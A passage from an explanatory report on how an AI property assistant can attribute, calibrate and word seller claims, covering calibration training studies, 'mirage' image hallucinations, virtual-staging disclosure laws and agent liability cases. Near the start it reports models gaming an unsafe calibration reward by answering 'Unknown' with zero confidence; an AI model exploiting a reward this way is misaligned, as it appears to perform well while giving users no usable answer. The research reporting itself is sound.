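| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
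| Correctness, with the Brier score counted double | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under the unsafe rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Calibration scores alone can miss this problem, because a model that always gives a wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. A property assistant trained this way might answer "unknown" to every question about wiring. Doubling the weight did almost no harm on a second maths set, so an unsafe reward does not always cause harm.

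A retest by other researchers supports RLCR's main result but shows a larger loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on maths and tested them on other subjects. Calibration error on those subjects was 0.48 to 0.53 when training rewarded only correctness, and 0.20 to 0.28 with RLCR. On maths, RLCR lowered the models' accuracy by 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points. The proof that honesty and accuracy go together applies to the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It reduced calibration error on the other subjects to 0.16 to 0.19, with smaller losses of accuracy on maths.

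### Why quiz results do not settle it for flats

These training experiments all use questions with an answer key, mostly in maths, general knowledge or code. On these questions, the model's doubt is largely about its own memory and reasoning. When a seller writes "rewired in 2019" in a listing, the model can read the claim perfectly, and the doubt is about whether to believe the seller. A model might learn to recognise when its algebra is unreliable without learning anything about how often sellers exaggerate.

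Calibration does not reliably carry over even from one kind of quiz to another. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a correction fitted on one set of maths word problems improved calibration on a harder set, but a correction fitted on the harder set generally made calibration worse on the easier one. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable benefit when moving between factual recall, logic and maths. *CALIBER* (2026) had more success outside its training data, but it describes the problem as challenging.

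The best evidence on the other side is *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), in which a separate model learned to judge confidence on maths and remained well calibrated on factual questions. This makes some transfer to property plausible. But the factual questions, like the maths problems, had fixed answers, and nobody gained from a wrong one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time, which would include a claim that a lift is broken.

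Testing an assistant on seller claims requires finding out whether the claims are true. The assistant would state a probability for "rewired in 2019" before anyone checks, and an electrician's report would later show whether the claim was true. A surveyor's measurement could be used to check the floor area. The listing itself must never be used as the correct answer, because RLCR would then give the full reward for repeating "62 square metres" with complete confidence, even if the flat measured 57.

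Such a test needs many flats. If a perfectly calibrated assistant gives each of 100 claims an 80 per cent chance of being true, anywhere from 72 to 88 could easily turn out to be true by chance. With 1,000 claims, the range narrows to about 775 to 825, which is enough to distinguish 80 per cent from 75. Buyers mostly pay for inspections of homes they already hope to buy or where something worries them, so the assistant's developer should have some randomly chosen flats inspected.

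The toolflation data are close to what is needed because Tang and colleagues released both the sellers' claims and the results of running each program. If an assistant learned from the four milder seller models that about 60 per cent of claims hold up, it would be badly overconfident about the Gemini sellers, whose claims hold up 28 per cent of the time. Even good outcome data go out of date when the sellers or their incentives change.

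### Why a probability still needs a source label

When a claim is estimated to be 80 per cent likely to be true, the right next step depends on where the estimate came from. If it rests on a survey that missed a locked storeroom, for example, the buyer needs to get the key and have that room checked rather than order a new survey.

The same evidence can also change one 80 per cent estimate and not another. Suppose a web page gives a surveyor's figure for the floor area. If the assistant's estimate already rests on that survey, the page should not change it. If the estimate is only a guess from how often sellers are right, the survey is new evidence, and a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability to 98 per cent. An assistant that had stored only "80 per cent" could not distinguish these cases, or identify which estimate to lower if the surveyor turned out to work for the seller.

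Guo and colleagues show that a model's doubt can usefully trigger a next step. They trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning whenever it was unsure, and a small classifier then decided whether to search for more evidence. The system sent 88.2 per cent of its wrong answers to a search, compared with 15.1 per cent before training. The next step was always a search, but for a claim about a flat it might be asking the seller, requesting the electrician's certificate or visiting with a tape measure, depending on where the claim came from.

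A source label cannot replace the probability, because claims with the same label can differ in how likely they are to be true. The seller reports both "two bedrooms" and "rewired in 2019", but the first is more likely to be true. A buyer can count the bedrooms at the viewing, so the seller has little to gain from a false number. The provenance record should therefore hold the probability beside the source label, with the date of the estimate and the figures behind it.

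*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that readers may put too much trust in a precise number. "57 per cent" would be falsely precise if the assistant knew only that between 10 and 40 per cent of the other sellers make the claim. The assistant should then give a range of 57 to 84 per cent. The buyer should ask for the electrician's certificate whether the probability is 57 or 84 per cent.

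## Photographs and the disclosure rules for virtually staged rooms

The picture of the furnished living room contains no text to quote or check, yet it may persuade the buyer more than anything the seller wrote. The assistant treats it as a reported claim because nobody has said who took it or when. The model may also describe the picture without having used it, and software may have changed how the room looks before the picture reached the listing.

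A virtually staged image is a property photograph in which someone has used software to add, remove or change furniture, finishes or other elements. It costs very little to make. *AB 723* (2025), an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, puts ordinary staging at about $500 to $600, while SmarterArticles' *Labels Will Not Stop Housefishing* (2026) cites one provider that sold AI staging from $12 a month in early 2024.

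### What a photograph can support

Suppose the picture shows a grey sofa, smooth white walls and a tall window with trees outside.

| In the picture | What a buyer may infer | What the picture cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A grey sofa and a rug | The flat comes furnished | Whether the furniture exists, or stays after the sale |
| Smooth white walls | The walls are sound | Damp behind the sofa, or marks that software removed |
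| Trees outside the window | The flat has a green view | Whether the trees are there, and what stands outside the frame |
| Plenty of floor around the sofa | The room is large | The room's size, because a wide lens or an undersized virtual sofa has the same effect |

The assistant can assert the left-hand column as a description of the picture. The middle column lists inferences about the room, and the right-hand column is mostly things to ask the seller. No column covers noise, so the trees don't support "a quiet street".

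### Answers about pictures the model never received

Even a plain description counts as an observation only if the model used the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images in 20 categories without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often add to prompts, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The descriptions included details such as car number plates and expiry dates.

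Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for cases where a model describes a photograph it never received and its answer gives no sign that the photograph is missing. They distinguish this from an ordinary hallucination, such as describing a fireplace in a real photograph of a room without one. They note that a failed upload can cause a mirage, so a buyer whose picture never arrived could still get a pleasant description of a living room.

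A correct answer about an image is weaker evidence that a model used the image than it seems. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six standard benchmarks when the images were missing. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it beat radiologists on held-out questions by more than 10 per cent on average. Living rooms are at least as predictable as benchmark questions, and a model that guessed "sofa, pale walls, wooden floor" would often be right. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image. If the answers hardly change, the model isn't relying on the image.

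Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten subject areas and found mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0 per cent. They built a detector that releases or withholds an answer based on how well the words of the question match the parts of the picture, as measured by a separate image model. The detector alone cut the mirage rate to 7.5 per cent. The best combination with other methods cut it to 6.4 per cent and correctly sorted 88.4 per cent of images as related to the question, unrelated, or blank.

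The other option is to retrain the model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) traces the problem partly to training data that pairs every question with its proper image, so the model is never corrected for answering without one. Its remedy includes a stage that teaches the model to tell a question's correct image from incorrect ones. Afterwards the model no longer described blank images. It still made mistakes when given a genuine image of the right kind but not the one the question was about, and it now declined to answer about some valid images.

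In property listings, the difficult case is a plausible photograph of the wrong property. A portal might attach a picture of the developer's show flat, or of the flat two floors up, and nothing in it would look out of place. Ordinary code can confirm that the file arrived and opens before the model gets the question, but only the provenance record can connect the file to the right flat, through the listing's address and whoever supplied the picture.

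### What signed metadata can establish

Most image files can carry metadata, such as a date and a camera model, but anyone can rewrite it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signed metadata that makes tampering detectable. It works like this:

1. A camera or editing program writes statements about the file, for example which device made it, when, and what edits followed.
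2. The program calculates a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anybody alters the image data.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. A certificate identifies the signer, which is often the maker of the camera or the software.
4. If another program that supports the standard edits the picture, it adds its own signed entry and refers back to the earlier version.

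Anyone can then recalculate the hash and check the signature. A valid result shows which certificate holder signed the image and its statements, and that neither has changed since, but not that the statements are true. An editing program's entry "colour adjusted" is a reported claim from a known source, and its reliability depends on the program that wrote it.

A camera's signature is more useful here because it provides the observer and the date that an observed claim needs. But the camera will also sign a photo of a screen showing a staged room. The signature also doesn't show that the room belongs to the advertised flat, unless the camera recorded a location and nobody removed it.

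Missing credentials prove very little, because many cameras never sign their images, websites often strip metadata when they resize pictures, and screenshots don't preserve it. Property photographs lose their history even earlier. SmarterArticles quotes HousingWire's account of photographers who deliver image files with no metadata and no record of the edits. A signed history may include a thumbnail of the earlier version but need not contain the full original, so it may not satisfy a law that requires the original.

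### California requires a label and the original

California's AB 723, codified as *Business and Professions Code section 10140.8*, has applied to homes on sale since 1 January 2026. It binds real estate brokers, salespeople and anyone acting on their behalf, but not owners who sell without an agent. It apparently also doesn't cover a picture that the owner edited and then gave to the agent, because its definition includes only images created by or at the direction of the people it binds. A picture without a label could therefore still be an altered one, even if every agent in California complied.

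An image counts as digitally altered if someone has used editing software or AI to add, remove or change elements in it. The statute's examples include furniture, fixtures, appliances, flooring, walls, paint colour, landscaping, facades and floor plans. They also include things outside the property, such as streetlights, utility poles, neighbouring buildings and the view through a window. The original draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in July 2025, covered only elements of the property itself, so an agent could have erased a pylon next door without a notice.

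Changes to lighting, sharpness, white balance, colour, angle, straightening, cropping and exposure are exempt, along with other common adjustments that do not change how the image represents the property. The exemption is sensible but leaves gaps. Erasing a utility pole requires a notice, but a photographer who stands where a tree hides the pole doesn't need one, because the image hasn't been edited. A replaced sky is harder to classify, because the sky is an element of the image but a real estate agent could argue that better weather doesn't change how the house is represented. The state's Department of Real Estate has been working on regulations that might settle such questions, according to a California Legislature analysis of a later bill.

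The notice must be reasonably conspicuous, appear on or next to the image, and state where readers can find the unaltered image. The advertisement must also include a link or QR code to a public web page that contains the unaltered image and clearly identifies it. On a website that the agent controls, the posting must include the unaltered image or link to it.

A disclosure notice can be placed beside the image instead of on it, so an assistant won't see the notice if a user uploads only the image file. In that case, the provenance record should contain "no label on the image; page not seen", which is a weaker entry than "no label".

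Section 10140.8 has no penalty of its own, but it is part of the state's Real Estate Law. Wilful violation of that law is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to six months in county jail, or both, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2025* (2026). The state's Real Estate Commissioner can also suspend or revoke a licence for substantial misrepresentation.

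A second law, signed on 27 September 2026, extends the rule to rentals from January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2025* (2026), it applies to anyone who advertises a rental with an altered image, including private landlords as well as agents. It also expressly covers images that AI generated from scratch, which the rule for sales does not mention. Landlords need not supply an original for a drawing or rendering that did not come from a camera. An agent who breaks the rental rule violates the licensing law, but the section sets no penalty for a landlord without a licence.

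### New York, Ontario and the United Kingdom

Other places have mostly asked for less, or have yet to make their rules final.

| Place | Who must disclose | Label | Original | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, sales | Brokers, salespeople and people acting for them | Yes | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| California, rentals | Anyone advertising with an altered image | Yes | Yes, with an exception for renderings | In force from January 2027 |
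| New York State | Brokers, sellers, owners and property managers | Yes | Yes, online | Bill in committee |
| New York City | Landlords, brokers and platforms, for rentals | Yes | Not in the announced wording | Proposal |
| Ontario | Real estate professionals | Yes | No such duty reported | Guidelines since October 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Traders, under general consumer law | No specific rule | No specific rule | Ban on misleading images in force |

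The New York State Assembly's bill, *An Act to amend the real property law* (2026), closely follows the early Californian draft, including its limit to elements of the property on offer. It adds a separate category for images that generative AI made in whole or in part. By its wording, an agent who used AI to erase the neighbour's pylon would have to label the image but might not have to supply the original, because the duty to supply originals mentions only "digitally altered" images. The bill contains no fines, and legislators could take it up when their session begins in January 2027, the Post Journal's *Limits on AI in real estate photos introduced* (2026) reports. New York law already prohibits misleading advertisements by licensed agents.

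In July, the New York City Mayor's Office announced in *Mayor Mamdani Releases "Rental Ripoff Report"* (2026) that the city would introduce its own rule requiring landlords to disclose altered pictures in rental listings. The planned wording, quoted in 6sqft's *New York legislation would require disclosure for AI-edited real estate listings*, calls for a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" and does not mention the original picture. The rule was still a proposal on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *New York City Sets School AI Limits, Proposes Rental Image Disclosures* (2026).

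Ontario's regulator, the Real Estate Council of Ontario, took the quicker route of updating its guidelines. Arsenych (2026) reports in *AI is becoming more common in real estate photos* that the council expects agents to check AI-generated content against the physical facts and to disclose when they use AI to stage or alter a photograph. Under provincial law, anyone who publishes misleading advertising must take it down and issue a correction or retraction. Québec's regulator, OACIQ, has a similar minimum. Its *Advertising* requires a visible statement such as "Image generated by artificial intelligence", including on images with added furniture.

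The flat in the running example is in England, where no rule specifically requires virtually staged photographs to be labelled. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act prohibits misleading actions and omissions in estate agents' descriptions, and breaches can be criminal offences, according to *Property descriptions*, the Isle of Anglesey County Council's guidance for Wales. The surveyors' body RICS says the Competition and Markets Authority treats edited pictures as misleading if they show a property as significantly better in design or specification than it is. The authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global turnover, according to the law firm Ashurst's *Free agent?*, and the same law covers claims made by AI agents, so it matters how an assistant words its answer.

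British agents lack a clear threshold for disclosing edits. The trading-standards team that used to advise them withdrew its guidance in May 2025, after the new Act replaced the older regulations (Propertymark's *NTSELAT guidance on property sales and lettings*). Loc reported in July 2026 that the technology had outpaced any specific guidance on disclosing edits (*AI-enhanced property photos raise transparency concerns*). A British agent who adds a sofa to a photo of an empty room may therefore be within the law without labelling it, so a buyer can't take a missing label as evidence that the furniture is real.

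### How often sellers disclose

The best available count is from Coraly, a company that sells AI listing tools to estate agents. It examined about 40,000 main listing photographs from four American portals (Zillow, Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com) in the first quarter of 2026 and found signs of digital alteration in 4,330 of them, or 10.8 per cent. Delozier (2026) reports in *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it* that more than 90 per cent of the altered pictures had no visible disclosure on the image, in the caption, in the description or in nearby text.

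Most of the edits were to the weather. Sky replacement featured in 69 per cent of the altered images, virtual staging made up about 10 per cent of the alterations, and object removal about 1.5 per cent. The rate also varied by what the photograph showed:

| Subject of the photograph | Share altered |
|---|---|
| Exterior | 13.1% |
| Living room | 6.4% |
| Bedroom | 5.9% |
| All interiors | 4.5% |
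| Kitchen | 0.7% |

Coraly has a commercial interest in these findings. It helped San Diego's multiple listing service, the shared database where agents post homes, build a system for complying with AB 723, according to Real Estate News' *How should MLSs, portals address AI-enhanced listing photos?* (2026). It also runs an index that scores portals on quality. Its founder discloses this interest in Online Marketplaces' *Real Estate Agents Are Among The Earliest AI Adopters In Any Industry* (2026) and adds that the detection is automated and probabilistic.

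Automated detection can distort a rate this low. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software catches 90 per cent of altered pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unaltered ones. If the true share of altered pictures is *x*, then:

0.90*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.108

This gives *x* = 6.8 per cent, and only 57 per cent of the flagged pictures would actually be altered. The disclosure figure would change too, because nobody puts a notice on a picture they haven't altered. If 90 per cent of all flagged pictures had no notice, about 82 per cent of the truly altered ones would have none. Most altered pictures would still be undisclosed, so moderate errors affect the main finding less than they affect the exact numbers.

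The study doesn't measure how well agents obey AB 723, because its sample covers the whole country and most states had no such law. Labels are rare almost everywhere, though the exact rate is uncertain. In a worldwide sample of 217,694 images from 23 portals, Coraly found visible labels on only 70 of roughly 23,000 altered images.

### Whether a label is enough

A label is easy to add and lets buyers know that the furniture shown may not be there, but it rarely identifies what else changed. In Britain, the estate agency Winkworth published a listing with a notice that AI had enhanced some of the photographs. After criticism online, the agency removed the pictures and acknowledged that one of them omitted a chimney breast and that some rooms looked larger than they were (Property Industry Eye's *Estate agents using AI to mislead homebuyers 'raise transparency issues'*). A buyer who read the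 notice would probably have assumed that only the furniture or lighting had been altered.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. The California Assembly committee's analysis quotes the artist DeAnn Wiley, who noticed while looking for a rental that AI staging tools were also cleaning up walls, paint and windows. The landlord may have asked the tool only to add a sofa. "Virtually staged" would be an honest label for the result, but readers would still trust how the walls look. With the original photograph next to it, they could see the difference. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, supported AB 2025 because it requires both the label and the original.

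Landlords' representatives accept labels but object to the duty to produce originals. Kevin Donnelly, head of an industry group called the Real Estate Technology & Transformation Center, told Bisnow that thousands of apartment communities in California would need new photography, and that he had heard estimates as high as thousands of dollars per property. Jonas Bordo, co-founder of the rental site Dwellsy, said that hardly anyone keeps original photographs (Bisnow, *The New Challenge For Apartment Managers*, 2026). According to Coraly's report, some photographers retouch the pictures and delete the originals before delivery, and some agents run a phone picture through a filter that saves only the edited version.

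The objection is reasonable for old pictures, because nobody can produce a file that no longer exists. It is much less persuasive about cost. The law applies only to altered images, so a landlord who has lost the original can replace the altered picture with an unedited one from a phone. The listing may look worse, but it needs no label or link. For new pictures, a line in the photographer's contract requiring the originals would solve most of the problem. The San Diego system scans each picture on upload, flags likely alterations, matches them to the originals and creates a public page where buyers can compare the two.

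While AB 723 was before the legislature, the California Association of Realtors pointed out a different problem. Other websites copy and resell listings, and agents can't control what happens to them there. The final text partly addresses this by putting the stricter duty only on websites that the agent controls. The problem remains for readers, because a copied picture can easily lose both its notice and its link.

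Canada's national listing feed avoids some of this by changing the default. According to REALTOR.ca, the feed's new rules allow websites to offer virtually staged views of a listing if the user chooses to see them, and the original must remain unchanged and available. A buyer there would see the original photograph first and could then add the furniture, which seems better than seeing the staged version first and having to look for the original.

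On balance, the case for the original photograph is stronger, at least for pictures taken from now on. Bordo estimates that about 8 per cent of American renters sign without visiting the unit, so they can't notice before signing that a chimney breast is missing from the picture. But the file a seller calls the original may itself have been edited.

### The living-room picture in three versions

The assistant might receive the seller's picture with a label, without one, or with the original photograph. Suppose the original shows an empty room with a brown stain under the window, while the staged picture shows the grey sofa and a clean wall.

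| What arrives | What the assistant may assert | What it may say only with attribution, a hedge or a mark of inference | What it may not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture labelled "virtually staged" | The listing marks the picture as virtually staged | The walls, window and view are as the seller's edited picture shows them | The room is furnished |
| Picture without a label | The listing's picture shows a furnished room | The furniture was there when somebody took the picture | The picture is unaltered, or the room is furnished now |
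| Picture with its original | The two pictures differ, and how | The room was empty and had a stain, according to the seller's original | The room has damp, or looks like this today |

When a photo is labeled as virtually staged, the assistant can readily believe the label, because a seller gains nothing by falsely admitting to an edit. It should tell the buyer to disregard the furniture, explain that the label doesn't show whether anything else changed, and suggest asking the seller for the original photo. Hinting that the seller is hiding something would be over-hedging, since virtual staging is common and the seller disclosed it.

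A missing label is almost no evidence that a picture is unaltered. If Coraly's figures held for this flat, the chance that software had altered a living-room picture would be 6.4 per cent before anyone looked for a label. With 90 per cent of altered pictures unlabelled, finding no label would lower that chance only to 5.8 per cent. If sellers labelled nine out of ten altered pictures, it would fall to 0.7 per cent, so better compliance would also make unlabelled pictures more useful as evidence. The figures are American and the flat is English, so the assistant should not quote 5.8 per cent to the buyer.

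Most unlabelled pictures are probably genuine, so the assistant needn't warn about AI with each one. It can say "The listing's photograph shows a furnished living room", which is accurate whether or not the furniture exists. If the buyer cares about the furniture, the assistant can suggest asking whether the sale includes it, which is worth asking even if the furniture is real. If the assistant notices that a window has two panes in one photograph and three in another, it should report the mismatch and mark any suspicion of editing as an inference.

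When the assistant has both the original photograph and the staged version, it should describe the room from the original and treat the staged version as a suggestion for furnishing it. If only the original shows a brown stain under the window, the assistant can assert that difference because it has both files. It should attribute the rest: "The seller's original photograph shows an empty room with a brown stain under the window." Calling the stain damp is an inference that a surveyor could check. The original remains a reported claim unless reliable camera data, such as a valid C2PA signature, supplies the device and the date.

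The fluent answer at the start of this example called the living room "bright", but none of the three versions supports that word. Even California exempts changes to lighting and exposure, so a brightened picture needs no label there. How bright the room looks in an untouched original depends on the camera's settings. The buyer will have to see the room in daylight to judge how bright it is.

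## Wording the answer

After sorting the claims about the flat, an assistant has to write an answer the buyer can use. Suppose the price is £310,000 and the buyer asks whether the flat is worth viewing. An assessor with no tie to the sale recorded the floor area as 57 square metres on the 2021 energy certificate.

### Three answers about the same flat

A poor answer repeats the seller's claims as facts and then builds on them:

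> This is a quiet 62-square-metre flat with 2019 wiring and a bright, furnished living room. At £5,000 a square metre it looks fairly priced, and you shouldn't need to budget for electrical work.

An over-hedged answer doubts everything:

> The flat is reportedly around 62 square metres, though I can't verify this. An energy certificate appears to give a different figure, but certificates can contain errors. The wiring might have been replaced, possibly in 2019. The street is said to be quiet, but noise is subjective. The lift may have a problem. I haven't inspected the property, so I'd suggest consulting a qualified professional before deciding anything.

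A good answer tells the buyer who is behind each important claim and what to do next:

> The flat may be worth viewing, but if you need the lift, I'd ask the managing agent about it first. You told me it was broken last week, and I don't know whether anyone has repaired it. The flat may also be smaller than advertised. The seller gives the floor area as 62 square metres, but an energy assessor measured 57 in 2021. At £310,000, that is £5,000 a square metre by the seller's figure, or about £5,440 by the assessor's. You could ask the seller what the 62 includes, and measure the rooms when you visit. The seller also describes the flat as "rewired in 2019", which could mean all or only part of the wiring. I haven't looked for a record of the work, so I'd ask for the electrician's certificate before you decide how much to set aside for repairs. The listing describes the street as quiet and includes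 a photograph of a furnished living room. You could also ask whether the furniture comes with the flat.

The lift comes first because a buyer who needs it could waste a journey. The buyer already knows about the fault, so it is useful to add that somebody may have fixed it and who would know whether they have.

Both floor areas now have a source. The word "measured" is used only for the assessor's figure, because nothing in the listing shows that anybody measured the 62. "May be smaller" is an inference from the mismatch, and asking what the 62 includes allows for an innocent explanation, such as a balcony. The over-hedged answer mentioned the mismatch but left out the certificate's figure, so the buyer couldn't tell whether the difference mattered.

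The good answer omits "fairly priced" because that relied on the seller's figure and on a comparison with other flats that the assistant never had. It also omits "bright", which has no support. It replaces "2019 wiring" with the seller's exact words and tells the buyer which document would show what the electrician did. It is about twice as long as the over-hedged answer, which is a real drawback, but most of the extra words are figures and things to ask for.

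### Where to put the source

A claim needs its source in the same sentence if it could change what the buyer does, especially if the source gains from it or another source contradicts it. Minor claims can share one source note if they come from the same source and appear together, as in "The listing gives these details: second floor, two bedrooms, gas heating." The note should come first, because a buyer who copies one line into a message to a partner will probably leave out a note at the end.

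The assistant should say that something is unknown when the reader would otherwise assume an answer. Many buyers assume that a lift works, so silence about it would mislead them. Few would assume anything about the date of the sofa photograph, so the assistant can leave that out. It should suggest a check if the buyer can carry it out and the result could change the decision. "Ask for the electrician's certificate" is better than "verify the wiring", because the buyer knows what to request and from whom.

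These templates cover most of the cases:

| Situation | Wording |
|---|---|
| An independent person measured it | An assessor measured [figure] in [year]. |
| Only the seller vouches for it | The seller describes the flat as "[exact words]". |
| Two sources disagree | The seller gives [figure], but [observer] measured [figure] in [year]. [Check] would settle it. |
| The assistant infers it | If [assumption], then [conclusion]. |
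| It may have changed | [Source] reported [fact] on [date]. I don't know whether it is still true. |
| A search found nothing | I searched [register] and found no [document]. |
| Nobody has searched | I haven't looked for [document]. |

The verb that introduces a claim matters as much as naming the source. "Gives" and "describes" are neutral, while "claims" suggests doubt and "confirms" implies that someone checked. "Points out" is the worst choice because it implies that the claim is true. "The seller points out that the street is quiet" names the seller as the source but still presents the claim as fact.

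### How readers take the wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge a model's answer from its wording. They asked 301 Americans to read three models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The newest model was GPT-4o. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

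People who read the models' ordinary explanations were also poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities did this fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, but the explanations conveyed very little of this information about reliability to readers.

In a second experiment, each explanation opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability. With those responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

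However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the expertise to find a better answer. On the questions where they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. A buyer who reads only that the wiring claim is uncertain is in much the same position, so there is good reason for the assistant to also say what check would settle it.

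The experiment is a limited guide to property descriptions because its phrases expressed the model's confidence in a quiz answer, not a seller's reliability, and Steyvers and colleagues did not test "probably" or "reportedly". "Probably" gives a rough likelihood but no source. "Reportedly" shows that there is a source without naming it, and some readers may take it as a sign of disbelief. "The seller describes" names the source without suggesting disbelief. Given the effect of length, the good answer's extra words may also make it seem more reliable than it is.

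The participants also had good reason to notice the caveats, because their task was to judge reliability and the caveat came first. Ordinary readers can miss a caveat. In the High Court of Australia's *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty Pty Limited* (2004), a buyer had studied an estate agent's single-sheet brochure closely enough to brief a designer and a builder from its survey diagram. He testified that he hadn't noticed the disclaimer on either side of the sheet. He had a reason to say so, because he was suing the agent, but the disclaimers were in small type and his testimony is believable.

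### Marking every claim or only some

One view is that an assistant should mark the source of every claim. Without a mark, the reader can't tell whether the assistant checked a claim or thought it unimportant, and an unmarked claim suggests direct knowledge. The assistant may also misjudge what matters, for example by treating a building's lift as a minor detail because it doesn't know that the buyer's mother uses a wheelchair. A developer can also enforce this rule with a simple program, whereas a rule to mark only the important claims requires judgement.

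The opposing view is that readers stop noticing a phrase that appears in every line. If "according to the seller" appears twenty times, the claim about the wiring looks no more doubtful than the number of bedrooms. The ERIS argument about old industrial sites, that readers learn nothing from a gap present in every report, also applies here. These phrases also make the answer longer, and Steyvers's participants trusted longer explanations more.

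The assistant should follow the first view in its record, where it labels every claim, and the second in its answer, where a claim gets its own attribution only if it could affect the decision. A shared note can cover the rest, and the reader should be able to get any source on request. Because the assistant may misjudge which claims matter, a developer can fix a list of subjects that always get their own source, such as floor area, wiring, damp and access. To test whether this works better, a developer could give each version to a group of buyers and compare what they check before making an offer.

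### Whether "the seller says" protects the speaker

Attribution helps the reader, but it may also protect whoever passes the claim on. *Butcher* is a close precedent, though an Australian one. An estate agent's brochure for a Sydney waterfront house included a survey diagram that put the high-water mark beyond the swimming pool. The buyers, who wanted to move the pool, agreed to pay A$1.36 million and then learned that the boundary might run through the pool. They sued the agent for misleading conduct.

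The High Court of Australia ruled three to two for the agent. The majority held that the agent had only communicated what the seller was representing, "without adopting it or endorsing it". The diagram was plainly a surveyor's work, and suburban estate agents don't present themselves as experts on boundaries. The buyers argued that the warning should have been next to the diagram, but the majority held that a general warning on each side of a short document was near enough, and that reasonable buyers in their position would have read it.

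It mattered that these buyers were shrewd, fairly wealthy and had professional advisers. The majority added that a different test might suit inexperienced people who buy in a hurry without advice. Many people who would ask an assistant about a flat fit that description.

The speaker can also lose the protection by adding something. In *Makings Custodian Pty Ltd v Orchid Avenue Realty Pty Ltd* (Queensland Court of Appeal, 2018), an agent sent a buyer documents that put a shopping centre's net rent at about A$607,000 a year, when its actual net income had been about A$298,000. The documents included a disclaimer at the back and a note that the agent was merely passing the information on (Leong, 2017, *Property buyer awarded $1.6M against a real estate agent*). But the agent's employee also told the buyer that an updated rent figure was net of all costs, and calculated that a 9 per cent return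 justified a price of A$6.9 million. At the same rate of return, the actual income would have justified about A$3.3 million.

The agent had to pay A$1,592,000 plus interest. According to HopgoodGanim's *When can a real estate agent be liable for statements*, the agent's argument that it had only passed on information failed partly because it went beyond the documents and endorsed calculations based on wrong figures. An assistant does the same when it divides the price by the seller's figure of 62 square metres and calls the resulting price per square metre fair. By this reasoning, writing "The seller gives 62 square metres" offers some protection, but not if the assistant treats the figure as settled in the next sentence.

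### Leaving things out under English law

The flat is in England, where the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has no general exemption for attributed claims. Even true information can count as misleading because of how a trader presents it. A trader can also make a misleading omission by leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, giving it unclearly or too late, or putting it where the consumer is unlikely to see it. A warning at the bottom of a long answer could therefore count as an omission.

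The trader breaks these rules only if the practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision. Official guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*, counts whether to view a property as such a decision. It also gives wheelchair users as an example of a group that may be vulnerable to claims about access. If an estate agent's assistant knew about the broken lift and didn't mention it to a wheelchair user, the estate agent would be taking a legal risk.

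A trader facing a criminal charge can argue that it relied on information from someone else, but must also prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. An agent who had the 2021 certificate on file but passed on only the seller's figure of 62 square metres would probably struggle to prove this. A separate defence protects businesses that publish advertisements and had no reason to suspect a problem. This defence suits a portal that displays the seller's text better than an assistant that rewrites it.

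The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. That responsibility covers what the agent leaves out as well as what it writes. Under the guidance, a service that compares deals should disclose which data it searched and any limitations in the results. The good answer makes a similar disclosure with "I haven't looked for a record of the work."

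These rules clearly apply to an assistant that an estate agent uses to sell homes, including homes that belong to private owners. It is less clear whether they apply to a general assistant that the buyer consults independently, because its developer supplies a service to the buyer but may not be promoting or supplying the flat. The Act does not mention this situation.

### A wrong chatbot and a sloping floor

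In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page with the correct rule, which excluded applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer.

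The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The link didn't help Air Canada, because customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Citing an accurate page may not excuse an assistant's inaccurate statement either.
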